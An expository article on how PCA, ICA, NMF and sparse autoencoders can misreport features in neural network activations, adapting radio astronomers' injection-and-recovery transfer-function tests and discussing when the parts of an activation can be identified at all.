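# Measuring the distortion that decomposition methods introduce into neural network activations

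## Activations, features and the ways a decomposition can misreport them

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained neural network represents internally. Much of it works on activations, the vectors a network computes between its input and its output, and splits each one into parts that a person might be able to name. The main decomposition methods are principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). All of them return parts for any data, and those parts are not guaranteed to match what the network represents. A method can return a property at half its real strength, blend it with another property, miss it entirely, or produce a part that corresponds to nothing in the network.

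### From neurons to directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token position. Researchers often read activations from the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a running total to which every layer adds its output. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with 26 layers, the residual stream vector at each token position has 2,304 entries.

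The simplest way to interpret activations, assigning one meaning to each neuron (a single coordinate of a layer's output), often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

Neurons can be polysemantic for more than one reason. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild one, rotation. If two properties lie along the two neuron axes of a plane and are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both. The properties' directions remain at right angles, and reversing the rotation restores the original arrangement. Training can also favour a polysemantic neuron. In an example from Bricken and colleagues with a single on-off neuron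 and four mutually exclusive properties, the network's training error is about 0.7 if the neuron fires for two properties and 0.8 if it fires for only one. The cause that matters most for decomposition is crowding, where a layer represents more properties than it has dimensions.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a property as a fixed direction in activation space, and how far the activation extends along that direction gives the property's strength. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers all properties, from a weak version, which covers some. The weak version has decent support, since simple linear classifiers can read many properties off activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes the model's output in the expected way. There are counterexamples to the strong version. Engels and colleagues, whose work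 Shi and colleagues review, found that language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane, which no single direction captures, though the circle may come from several correlated features sharing too few dimensions. Most decomposition work still assumes that properties are directions, and uses "feature" to mean a property that the network represents as a direction with a strength.

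The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that they can do this when each feature is absent most of the time. The features' directions then have to overlap, which causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up some of the others. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is on at strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the features' true strengths exactly. If all three features are on at equal strength, they cancel, and the activation is the same as when nothing is on. The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur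 together. Barez and colleagues point out that it remains an open question whether large language models use superposition, since polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

### Four ways to choose the parts

All four methods write an activation x as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ z_i d_i

Each d_i is a fixed direction, each z_i is a score that varies between activations, and b is a constant offset. A component is one direction together with its scores. The right-hand side is the reconstruction, and subtracting it from x gives the residual. Many choices of directions and scores fit the same data about equally well, so each method needs a further rule to pick one.

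PCA sets b to the mean activation. It then picks directions one at a time, each being the direction along which the activations vary most among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. An activation's score for a direction is its projection onto that direction.

ICA looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent across the data. It cannot separate sources with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Standard ICA and PCA return at most as many components as the activation has dimensions, which is too few if superposition holds.

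NMF requires both the directions and the scores to be non-negative, so parts add up and never cancel. Because activations usually contain negative entries, work on neural networks has mostly used Semi-NMF, which requires only the scores to be non-negative.

An SAE allows far more directions than dimensions, and in exchange permits only a few non-zero scores for any one activation. It is itself a small neural network. Its encoder computes the scores and its decoder computes the reconstruction x̂:

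z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise

L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_i| ]

where E stands for the average over activations. The squared term charges for the residual. The other term, the L1 penalty, charges for the total of the scores, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Charging for the number of active latents would express the aim more directly, but a count gives the training procedure no slope to follow. Designers also usually fix the length of every decoder column at 1. Otherwise training could halve the scores, double the directions, and lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

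Bricken and colleagues applied this design to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They chose it over classical solvers partly because it scales to very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a strong solver might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

The main variants differ in how they control which latents fire:

- L1: the design above, whose penalty pushes down every score, including the correct ones.
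- TopK: the encoder keeps the k largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK: the encoder keeps the largest values across a whole batch of activations, so that k holds only on average.
- JumpReLU: each latent has its own threshold, which training sets, and values above it pass through unchanged.
- Matryoshka: BatchTopK with nested dictionaries, in which a small group of latents has to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that contains it, and so on.

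### Four errors in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents two features. "The text is in French" has direction (1, 0), and "the text is about law" has direction (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and they overlap with a cosine of 0.6. Let b be zero. The table shows one case of each error.

| Error | Activation | Components and scores | Reconstruction | Residual |
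|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | French at 2: (2, 0) | (1, 0) with score 1.5 | (1.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Mixed | French at 2: (2, 0) | (0.89, 0.45) with score 1.79 | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.4, −0.8) |
| Missing | Law at 2: (1.2, 1.6) | (1, 0) with score 1.2 | (1.2, 0) | (0, 1.6) |
| Spurious | Law at 2: (1.2, 1.6) | (0.89, 0.45) with score 1.79; (−0.45, 0.89) with score 0.89 | (1.2, 1.6) | (0, 0) |

When a decomposition recovers a feature too weakly, the direction is right and only the score is wrong. In the mixed case, the component lies halfway between the two features. Its reconstruction, (1.6, 0.8), is exactly what French at 1 plus law at 1 would produce, although the text has nothing to do with law. In the missing case, no component exists for law. Because the two directions overlap, part of the law feature still shows up in the French component, which scores 1.2 on a text with no French in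 it.

The spurious component is (−0.45, 0.89), which points along the difference between law and French. A researcher who collected the texts on which it scores highly might well look for some third property that the network does not represent. The residual is zero, so checking it would not expose the mistake. PCA picks exactly the two directions in this example when French and law vary independently and by the same amount.

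### Explained variance and recovery

The usual measure of a decomposition is explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean. The formula doesn't use the true features, so anyone can compute it for any network.

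Measures of recovery require known true features. A feature's cosine match is the highest cosine between its direction and that of any component; a perfect match is 1. Precision is the share of a latent's firings at which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances at which the latent fires.

Any two non-parallel directions in the plane can reconstruct every point, so explained variance can reach 1 however badly the components fit the features. Suppose, for the halfway and difference components in the table, that French and law are each on in 10% of texts, independently and at equal strength, and that a component fires when its score is above zero. The halfway component then fires whenever either feature is on, which is in 19% of texts. It detects French with recall 1 but precision 0.53, although its cosine with French is 0.89. The difference component fires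 exactly when law is on and French is off, so it detects law with precision 1 and recall 0.9, although its cosine with law is 0.45. Explained variance, direction and firing therefore have to be checked separately.

Explained variance also barely drops when a decomposition misses a rare feature, because it weights each feature by how much it varies, and a feature that is almost always off hardly varies. If French is on in 10% of texts and law in 0.1%, a decomposition that has only the French component and misses law entirely still has an explained variance of about 0.993.

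Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found the same gap at larger scale in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs whose number of latents and sparsity matched the data. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 0.67 of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine match above 0.8. This test is lenient because one component can count for several features. A component halfway between two features matches both if the cosine between those features exceeds 0.28. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data, so the failure is not inevitable. When the features differed widely in frequency, explained variance was about 0.71, and three of the four SAE types recovered 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent.

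These data contain no noise, and the true directions with the true scores would reach 1, so an experimenter who knew that maximum would see that 0.67 indicates a problem. On a real network, nobody knows the maximum. According to Shi and colleagues, the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, but that figure alone is not enough to distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one.

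### Real networks come without a list of features

The main difficulty is that the true features of a trained network are unknown. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a single measure of whether their SAE was working, but found nothing satisfactory. They also took no position on whether networks are made of features in any deep sense or whether features are just a convenient way to describe them after the fact.

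The size of a dictionary does not show how many features there are, because the experimenter chooses it. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever fired. The researchers who released Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warned that many of their latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not prove the existence of 30 million features.

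Labels help in part, because anyone can mark which texts are in French and compute a latent's precision and recall against the marks. For networks that play board games, the state of the board supplies the labels. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a chess-playing network and scored how well single latents classified properties of the board, where 1 is the best possible score. Shi and colleagues report 0.48 for the best dictionaries, compared with 0.98 for linear classifiers trained with the labels. So the activations contained the information, but the dictionaries failed to isolate much of it. Labels cover only the properties that somebody thought to name, though, and they cannot show that a component without a label is spurious.

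To measure cosine match or count every feature that the decomposition misses, the experimenter has to set the features. One way to do this is to generate the activations artificially, as Korznikov and colleagues did. The other is the injection test, which adds a known signal to the data and measures how much of it the decomposition recovers.

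## Injection-and-recovery tests and the transfer function

Radio astronomers face a similar problem, and their experience is useful for testing decompositions of activations. They use PCA to remove unwanted emission from maps of the sky, but it also removes some of the emission they want to keep. To estimate this loss, they add a simulated signal to the real data, repeat the analysis, and measure how much of the signal remains. They have checked the procedure on simulations with known answers, and in one experiment they found that an earlier estimate of the loss had been far too low.

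### How PCA removes part of the signal

Neutral hydrogen emits radio waves with a wavelength of 21 cm. The further away the hydrogen is, the more the expansion of the universe stretches these waves on their way to Earth, so maps of the sky at many neighbouring frequencies together form a three-dimensional map of hydrogen. MeerKAT, an array of 64 radio dishes in South Africa, makes such maps. But our galaxy and other bright sources emit at the same frequencies. Barberi-Squarotti, Bernal and colleagues (2024), in *MeerKLASS L-band deep-field intensity maps*, report that these foregrounds are three to five orders of magnitude brighter than the hydrogen signal.

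Foregrounds change smoothly with frequency, while the hydrogen signal fluctuates from one frequency to the next. Each line of sight gives a vector with one entry per frequency channel, which corresponds to an activation in a neural network. The first few PCA directions of these vectors capture nearly all of the foregrounds. Astronomers project those directions out and keep the residual:

X_clean = X − U S Uᵀ X

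X is the observed data, the columns of U are the PCA directions, and S selects the first few of them. Interpretability researchers mostly do the reverse, keeping the reconstruction and setting the residual aside, but any signal missing from one is in the other.

In *The foreground transfer function for HI intensity mapping signal reconstruction*, Cunnington, Wolz and colleagues (2023) traced the signal loss to two sources, one of which is overlap between the hydrogen signal and the foregrounds. At large scales the hydrogen signal also varies slowly with frequency, so removing even perfectly estimated foreground directions removes some of it.

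The other source is that astronomers cannot run PCA on the foregrounds alone, so they compute the directions from the covariance of the foregrounds and hydrogen combined. That covariance includes a term for the hydrogen itself and terms for chance correlations between the two, which tilt the directions slightly towards the hydrogen. The first direction hardly moves, because the foregrounds dominate it. Later directions move more, because the foregrounds contribute less to each successive one while the hydrogen contributes about equally to all.

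Cunnington and colleagues separated the two effects in a simulated sky of 256 × 256 lines of sight and 256 frequency channels, where they knew the hydrogen and the foregrounds exactly. In one test they projected the bent directions out of only the foregrounds. This still removed about 5% of the hydrogen power at the largest scales, because the subtracted foregrounds carried an imprint of the hydrogen. They also tried to repair the bent directions by smoothing them, but this made the result worse.

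### The recipe

Astronomers describe a map by its power spectrum, which gives the strength of the map's variation at each spatial scale. They label each scale by a wavenumber k, which is smaller for larger scales. The cross-power of two maps gives the strength of the variation they share. The transfer function T(k) is the fraction of the hydrogen signal's power that survives cleaning at scale k, so T(k) = 1 means no loss.

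The recipe of Cunnington and colleagues has seven steps:

1. Clean the observed data X by removing N PCA directions, and measure the power of the result. It is too low by an unknown amount.
2. Simulate a map of hydrogen, M, with the same dimensions as the data. This is the mock.
3. Add the mock to the observed data, compute new PCA directions from the sum, and remove the first N of them.
4. Subtract the cleaned data from step 1. The remainder, M_clean, is mostly the mock as it looks after cleaning.
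5. Divide the cross-power of M_clean and M by the power of M.
6. Repeat with other mocks, 100 by default, and average the ratios to get T(k).
7. Divide the power from step 1 by T(k).

Writing P for power and cross-power, steps 5 and 6 are

T(k) = mean over mocks of P(M_clean, M) / P(M, M)

Step 3 matters most because computing the directions again lets the mock distort them as the real hydrogen did, so the mock undergoes both kinds of loss. The match is imperfect because the observed data already contain real hydrogen, so the real hydrogen and the mock both distort the directions. Cunnington and colleagues compared this with an ideal case in which they injected mocks into pure foregrounds, and found little difference.

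Step 4 reduces scatter. The cleaned data contain real hydrogen and leftover foregrounds unrelated to the mock, which would otherwise make the ratio vary from one mock to the next. But an astronomer who wants error bars for the final measurement should leave step 4 out, because that scatter includes noise and leftover foregrounds, which belong in the error. Barberi-Squarotti and colleagues explored error estimates of this kind for real MeerKAT maps built from 62 hours of observation per dish.

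### How well the correction works

Removing 12 directions from the simulated map reduced its power at the largest scales by more than 50%. Dividing by T(k) restored the power to within 1% of the true value over much of the range. The accuracy was best at smaller scales and when only 8 directions were removed. At the largest scales, where the correction is largest, the scatter between mocks could exceed 5%. The average stabilized after about 20 mocks.

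The mocks did not have to be very realistic. Cunnington and colleagues changed one property of the mock hydrogen at a time, by up to 100% in either direction, and then estimated that property from the corrected data. The bias stayed below about 5% and was largest when the mocks left out an effect entirely, such as the blurring by the telescope. A fourfold error in the amount of hydrogen gave a bias under 1%.

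A transfer function applies only to the dataset and choices it was computed for. When Cunnington and colleagues cut the depth of their simulated survey from 256 channels to 64, removing four directions destroyed over 75% of the power at the largest scales, compared with at most 30% at full depth. The loss grew because four directions are a larger share of 64 channels. A high transfer function also doesn't prove that a method is good. Adding instrumental noise raised the transfer function, because the noise then changed the directions more than the hydrogen did, but the cleaning got worse. Finally, the test doesn't tell the analyst how many directions to remove, which *Bayesian component separation and power spectrum estimation* (2026) lists as a disadvantage of the approach.

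### An underestimated loss

The Precision Array for Probing the Epoch of Reionization (PAPER) searched for much older hydrogen, from the period when the first stars formed. It did not detect the hydrogen's signal, so the result was an upper limit on its power. If an analysis destroys signal without anyone noticing, the limit will be too low and will appear to rule out theories that are still possible.

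*PAPER-64 Constraints on Reionization* (2015) reported a limit of (22.4 mK)² at redshift 8.4. The analysis weighted the data by the inverse of a covariance matrix, which reduces the weight of the directions that vary most instead of deleting them. The PAPER team had compared signal levels before and after this stage and estimated the typical loss at under 2%. *Characterizing Signal Loss in the 21 cm Reionization Power Spectrum* (Cheng, Parsons and colleagues, 2018) found that this was a serious underestimate and that the limit had to be raised. *A simplified, lossless re-analysis of PAPER-64* (2019) left out the lossy steps and arrived at (200 mK)² at nearly the same redshift, about 80 times the original limit in power.

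The problem arose because the team had estimated the covariance from the same data they then weighted with it. Cheng and colleagues show that this makes the estimated directions correlate with the data, including its signal, and that the signal loss grows as the number of independent samples falls. In the extreme case of a single observation, PCA's first direction is that observation, signal included, and removing it leaves nothing. The effect is small with very many observations, but an analyst who runs PCA on a few hundred activations from a 2,304-dimensional residual stream should expect to see it.

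### A direction at 30 degrees

Suppose the signal is a vector s of length 1, and cleaning removes its component along a unit vector u at 30° to s. The removed component has length cos 30° ≈ 0.87. The remainder has length sin 30° = 0.5, and since power is length squared, 25% of the power is left.

The remainder no longer points along s. It has a component of 0.25 along s and about 0.43 at right angles to s. Their squares are about 0.06 and 0.19, which add up to the surviving power of 0.25. So three quarters of the surviving power is now in a direction where there was no signal.

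In this example, the loss factor is 0.25 both for the cross-power between the cleaned and original signals and for the power of the cleaned signal. Astronomers had been puzzled about whether the two factors should be equal, because the cleaned map enters the cross-power once and the power twice, which suggests T for the first and T² for the second. Cunnington and colleagues saw the same equality in their simulations, and Chen (2025), in *A quadratic estimator view of the transfer function correction*, proved that it holds whenever the cleaning removes a fixed set of perpendicular directions, because projecting a second time changes nothing.

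The transfer function restores the right total, but some of the power measured at one scale has come from other scales, an effect Chen calls mode-mixing. In a deliberately extreme simulation with 40 directions removed, the corrected power at large scales did not match the input, because much of it had come from smaller scales, where the hydrogen varies less. Real MeerKAT maps have needed only 4 to 10 directions removed, so the problem is milder there but still present. *meer21cm* (2026), a software pipeline for such maps, still leaves the mixing out of its model.

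Chen also disagrees with Cunnington and colleagues about step 3. He would clean the mock with the directions from the original data, without recomputing them, and deal with mixing separately. Cunnington and colleagues had tested two versions with fixed directions and found that they underestimated the loss by up to about 30%. They attribute the underestimate to the bending. The fixed directions have adapted to the real hydrogen and not to the mock, so the mock loses less than the real hydrogen does. Chen attributes the underestimate to mixing.

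The first explanation looks stronger. Cunnington and colleagues normally compared cross-powers, which have no mixing in Chen's own derivation. His proof also treats the removed directions as given, although they depend on the data, and this dependence led the PAPER team into error. Current practice is still to recompute the directions. Tassie, Cunnington and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting redshift space distortions with forthcoming 21cm intensity maps from MeerKLASS*, which Chen co-authored, do so after each injection.

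For activations, it makes sense to keep both versions of the test. Keeping the directions fixed measures what an existing decomposition does to a signal, while recomputing them measures what the method does when the signal is part of the data from the start.

### The frozen test

Nobody appears to have applied the astronomers' method to a language model under that name. The most similar experiments pass steering vectors (directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's output) through SAEs. The two tests below are therefore new adaptations of the method to activations, and no published study has validated them in this form.

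Take a decomposition that someone has already fitted, and write x̂(x) for its reconstruction of the activation x. Choose a direction v of length 1 and a strength a. Add a·v to x, and record how much the reconstruction changes:

Δ = x̂(x + a·v) − x̂(x)

Taking the difference does the work of step 4 in the recipe, since everything the reconstruction already contained cancels. The gain is the part of the change that lies along v, per unit of injected strength:

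g = ⟨v, Δ⟩ / a

Here ⟨v, Δ⟩ is the inner product, which gives the length of Δ's projection onto v. Leakage is the rest of the change, again per unit of injected strength:

ℓ = Δ/a − g·v

A perfect reconstruction has g = 1 and ℓ = 0. We can calculate the residual's gain and leakage in the same way. Because the changes in the reconstruction and residual add up to a·v, their gains add up to 1 and their leakages cancel. If PCA returns the single direction u from the 30° example, the reconstruction has a gain of 0.75 and the residual has a gain of 0.25, and each has a leakage of length 0.43.

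This example shows the test's results when the errors are known. As before, French has direction (1, 0) and law has direction (0.6, 0.8). Each row of the table shows the result of injecting one feature at strength 2 into an activation with no active features. We assume that scores are proportional to the input.

| Error | Components | Injected | Gain | Length of leakage | Change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
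| Too weak | (1, 0), with scores 25% too low | French | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mixed | (0.89, 0.45) | French | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| Missing | (1, 0) | Law | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.2 |
| Spurious | (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89) | Law | 1 | 0 | 1.79 and 0.89 |

A feature that is recovered too weakly has a low gain and no leakage, while mixing causes leakage. The missing feature still has a gain of 0.36 because it overlaps with French, so a gain well above zero does not prove that a component for the feature exists. For a single component whose scores are exact projections, the gain is the squared cosine between the component and v, so even a poor match can produce a fairly high gain.

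The test fails in the last row for the same reason explained variance does. The reconstruction is perfect, so the gain is 1 and the leakage is 0 for every injection. PCA with all its components kept would pass in the same way on any network. To catch this, the experimenter also has to look at the scores. Injecting law changes both scores, and because the components are perpendicular, the squared change can be divided between them, with 80% going to the halfway component and 20% to the difference component. A decomposition with a component for law alone would put all of the change in that component. Leakage between components is a separate quantity from leakage between directions, and a report on an injection test should give both.

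Even then, the frozen test, like labels, cannot show that a component is spurious, because a component that responds to none of the injected signals may match a feature that nobody thought to inject.

### The refitted test

The frozen test takes the components as they are. Many of the errors arise earlier, while the method is choosing its components, and to study those the experimenter has to inject the signal before the fit:

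1. Fit the decomposition to the original activations and keep its reconstructions x̂(x).
2. Mark a random share p of the activations and add a·v to each of them.
3. Fit a new decomposition to the altered data with the same settings, and call its reconstructions x̂′.
4. For every activation, subtract the old reconstruction from the new one and project the difference onto v.
5. Take the average over the marked activations, subtract the average over the unmarked ones, and divide by a. This is the refitted gain.

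Unlike the frozen gain, the refitted gain depends on how common the feature is, and the two can be far apart. Suppose v is one of the original PCA directions, the activations have a variance of 0.1 along it, and the last direction the analyst keeps has a variance of 0.3. PCA then drops v, so the frozen gain is 0 at any strength.

Injecting v at strength 2 into 10% of the activations adds 2² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the variance along v, for a total of 0.46. The new fit keeps v, and the refitted gain is 1. If only 0.1% of the activations receive the signal, the added variance is 0.004, the new fit still drops v, and the gain is 0 again. The tests with and without refitting are both right, because the existing decomposition has no component for v, but the method would have produced one if the feature had been common enough.

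In the 10% case, keeping v also means dropping the direction that used to come last, because the number of components is fixed. Comparing the old and new components shows which features a new one displaces, which the frozen test can't show. The experimenter can also choose which activations to mark. Marking only those where a second feature is on, for instance, would test whether the method merges two features that occur together. These activations differ from the rest even before the injection, so the comparison needs a refit without the signal as a baseline.

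SAE training starts from random numbers, so two SAEs fitted to identical data will differ somewhat. A refit with nothing injected is a useful baseline because it shows how much of the change comes from refitting alone. Tassie and colleagues needed a similar check in their simulations. They were looking for a pattern that the hydrogen's motion produces, but a model without that motion still showed a pattern of the same type, mainly because the telescope blurs the sky in some directions and not in others.

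PAPER shows that a method fitted to too few samples will fit whatever they contain. Astronomers lose signal this way because they keep the residual. In a refitted test that keeps the reconstruction, the same overfitting makes the gain look too high. For example, PCA fitted to a single activation returns any injected signal in full, and would do the same for noise. Measuring the gain on activations that were not used in the fit avoids this problem.

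The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. Fitting a new PCA takes little, but a new SAE requires a complete training run, and the astronomers' simulations needed about 20 mocks for a stable average. An experimenter could inject many signals into one run, but this would make the data more crowded than the original activations.

### The limits of injection

Once the directions are fixed, the astronomers' cleaning is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output, and other signals don't affect how much of a given signal gets through. In Chen's derivation, this is why the choice of mock hardly matters. An SAE encoder is not linear. For example, a latent's encoder might subtract 0.5 from its input and set negative results to zero. If the feature is initially off, an injection at strength 0.4 has a gain of 0, one at strength 1 has a gain of 0.5, and one at strength 10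 has a gain of 0.95. If the feature is already on at strength 2, the gain is 1 for all three injections. Response curves differ between SAE encoders, and none can be described by a single number. We therefore can't assume that the tolerance for wrong mocks that Cunnington and colleagues found extends to SAEs.

Other features can also change the gain. In the earlier example of three features 120° apart, with negative readings set to zero, injecting the first feature when nothing else is on gives a gain of 1. If the second feature is already on at the same strength, the gain falls to 0.75. The first feature's score is then only half the injected strength, and the second feature's score drops by half even though its actual strength has not changed.

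The decomposition may not be at fault here. Features arranged like this should rarely occur together, so the experimenter may have built an activation that the network never produces. Adding a feature for "the text is in French" to an activation from the middle of a computer program raises the same doubt. It helps to choose strengths from the range observed along v in the network's own activations, and to inject only where the feature could plausibly occur. Neither guarantees a realistic activation, because the network might change several directions at once whenever the feature appears.

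An injection test also assumes a particular form for the feature. *Revealing cosmological fluctuations in 21cm intensity maps with MeerKLASS* (2025) states that, for telescope data, the correction is accurate only if the mocks adequately sample the ways in which signal and foregrounds interact in the real data. Astronomers can build mocks from a physical theory of hydrogen, but interpretability researchers rely on the linear representation hypothesis, and the injected signal a·v is a faithful mock only where that hypothesis holds. For example, if a network represents the days of the week as a circle, injecting one direction tests only part of the representation and not its circular shape.

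Finally, a method's success in recovering one signal does not show that it will recover others. Seismologists use the travel times of earthquake waves to map how fast the waves move in different parts of the Earth's interior. To check such a map with the checkerboard test, they invent an Earth with alternating fast and slow blocks, calculate the travel times it would produce, and see whether their method recovers the blocks. *On the use of the checker-board test to assess the resolution of tomographic inversions* (Lévêque, Rivera and Wittlinger, 1993) showed that a method can recover small structures well and large ones badly. Many had taken a sharp checkerboard as evidence that the method would also recover anything larger than the blocks.

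Foreground cleaning behaves the same way. With four frequency channels and one removed direction, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), cleaning leaves the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) unchanged and completely removes the constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1). An astronomer who injected only the alternating signal would conclude that the cleaning was harmless. Earlier work had validated the transfer function for the average power at each scale. To guard against a similar risk, Tassie and colleagues validated it again with 100 mocks for the difference between directions along and across the line of sight before using it on that quantity.

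For a linear decomposition, frozen tests on as many independent directions as the activation has dimensions determine the response to every other signal. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B requires 2,304 such tests. They are not enough for a nonlinear encoder, because its response to two features together does not follow from its response to each one alone.

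## When the parts of an activation can be separated at all

An injection test measures what a decomposition does to a signal, but a low gain does not show that a better method would have recovered more of it. Two different sets of features can produce the same activations, in which case no method can determine which set the network uses. Parts are separable when the data determine them uniquely, apart from order, sign and scale.

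Activations alone do not determine their parts. Ignoring the offset b, an activation is x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds the scores. For any invertible matrix R, the directions DR with the scores R⁻¹z give the same x. The methods use different rules to exclude these alternatives. PCA's rule leaves a single answer whenever the variances along its directions all differ. That answer matches the features only if their directions are at right angles and their strengths are uncorrelated. Under superposition, the directions cannot all be at right angles. ICA, NMF and sparse dictionaries do not require right angles and rely on other properties of the features.

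### Independent sources

ICA treats feature strengths as sources that the network has mixed. *Independent Component Analysis, a New Concept?* (Comon, 1994) proved that the mixture determines the sources if they are statistically independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and there are no more sources than dimensions. Independence means that the value of one source gives no information about the value of another.

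The Gaussian exception comes from a symmetry. Two independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1 have the joint density

p(s₁, s₂) ∝ exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the pair by any angle θ:

u₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ

u₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

The rotation leaves the distance unchanged, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. Every angle gives an equally good pair of sources, so more data would not help choose between them.

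With other distributions, the rotation can be detected. Suppose two independent sources are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that the data are the four corners of a square. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each new score is 1.41, 0 or −1.41. The new scores are still uncorrelated and have equal variances, so PCA cannot distinguish them from the originals. But they are no longer independent, because whenever one is 0 the other is not, and ICA can use this dependence to find the correct rotation.

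Features that are usually off have strongly non-Gaussian strengths, so the Gaussian exception is a minor problem for activations. The limit on the number of sources and the assumption that they are independent are more serious problems under superposition.

### What whitening does to correlated sources

Most ICA algorithms begin by whitening the data, which means transforming them linearly so that the scores are uncorrelated and have variance 1. They then consider only rotations, which keep the scores uncorrelated, so the components cannot match the true sources if those sources are correlated.

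Take two sources with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance matrix C has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Symmetric whitening, which changes the sources as little as possible, multiplies them by C^(−1/2). The correlations between the resulting components and the original sources are the entries of C^(1/2):

- with its own source: (√1.5 + √0.5)/2 ≈ 0.966
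- with the other source: (√1.5 − √0.5)/2 ≈ 0.259

A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so sources with a correlation of 0.5 are 60° apart. Whitening pushes them to 90°, turning each by 15°. Each component is then 15° from its own source and 75° from the other, so its correlations with them are cos 15° = 0.966 and cos 75° = 0.259.

No later rotation can improve on this, since no uncorrelated pair has a higher average correlation with the two sources. The same limit applies to PCA because its scores are also uncorrelated. When the sources have a correlation of 0.9, the highest possible average correlation falls to 0.847, and each component has a correlation of 0.531 with the wrong source.

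An injection test would also reveal the mixing. The first component is 1.115 s₁ − 0.299 s₂, so injecting the second source alone at strength 1 lowers the first component's score by about 0.3. That score is positively correlated with the second source across the data, so an analyst who looked only at correlations would get the sign of the leakage wrong.

### Non-negative parts that sometimes appear alone

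In NMF, activations are sums of parts weighted by non-negative scores, so they lie in a cone whose edges are the directions of the parts. The parts can therefore be found only if the data determine where those edges are.

Suppose the true parts are (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). If neither is ever more than three times as strong as the other, all the data lie between the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Those two directions then fit the data perfectly, even though they are not the true parts. If each part sometimes appears alone, the data reach the edges of the true cone, so no narrower cone can fit them.

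The wider cone with edges (1, 0) and (0, 1) also reproduces every activation in this example with non-negative scores. Excluding it requires each part to have an entry that no other part uses, which would put the true edges at the border of the region that NMF allows.

Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, studied images assembled from parts. They showed that the decomposition is unique if every part appears alone on at least one pixel (separability) and the data contain every combination of the parts' possible forms.

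Semi-NMF, the usual version for activations, lets the directions have negative entries. This removes the border, so nothing stops the cone from widening. Even if every feature sometimes appears alone, the analyst still needs another rule, such as choosing the narrowest cone that contains the data.

Non-negativity can also separate features within the network itself. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove that in a classifier with exactly as many neurons as underlying variables, each neuron encodes a single variable if activations cannot be negative and training favours small ones. In their simulations, networks without this constraint still mixed variables. The proof assumes a particular distribution for the variables and excludes superposition.

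### How many active features a sparse dictionary can separate

When there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many sets of scores fit each activation. A sparse dictionary allows at most k non-zero scores per activation, which leaves only one set under certain conditions.

Suppose two different codes (sets of scores), z and z′, each have at most k non-zero entries and give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so some set of 2k or fewer columns of D must be linearly dependent. The spark of D is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, so every code with k active features is unique if spark(D) > 2k. Zhou and Klindt use this condition to show when a sparse dictionary could recover a classifier's underlying variables from its activations.

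Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, because it involves checking an enormous number of groups of columns. The coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two columns, is easy to compute and puts a lower limit on the spark. If m columns of length 1 are dependent, some combination Σ cᵢdᵢ is zero. Take the column with the largest coefficient, in absolute value, and project the sum onto it. The other m − 1 columns must cancel that coefficient, but each contributes at most μ times its size. So μ(m − 1) ≥ 1, which means that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. The code is therefore unique whenever

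k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

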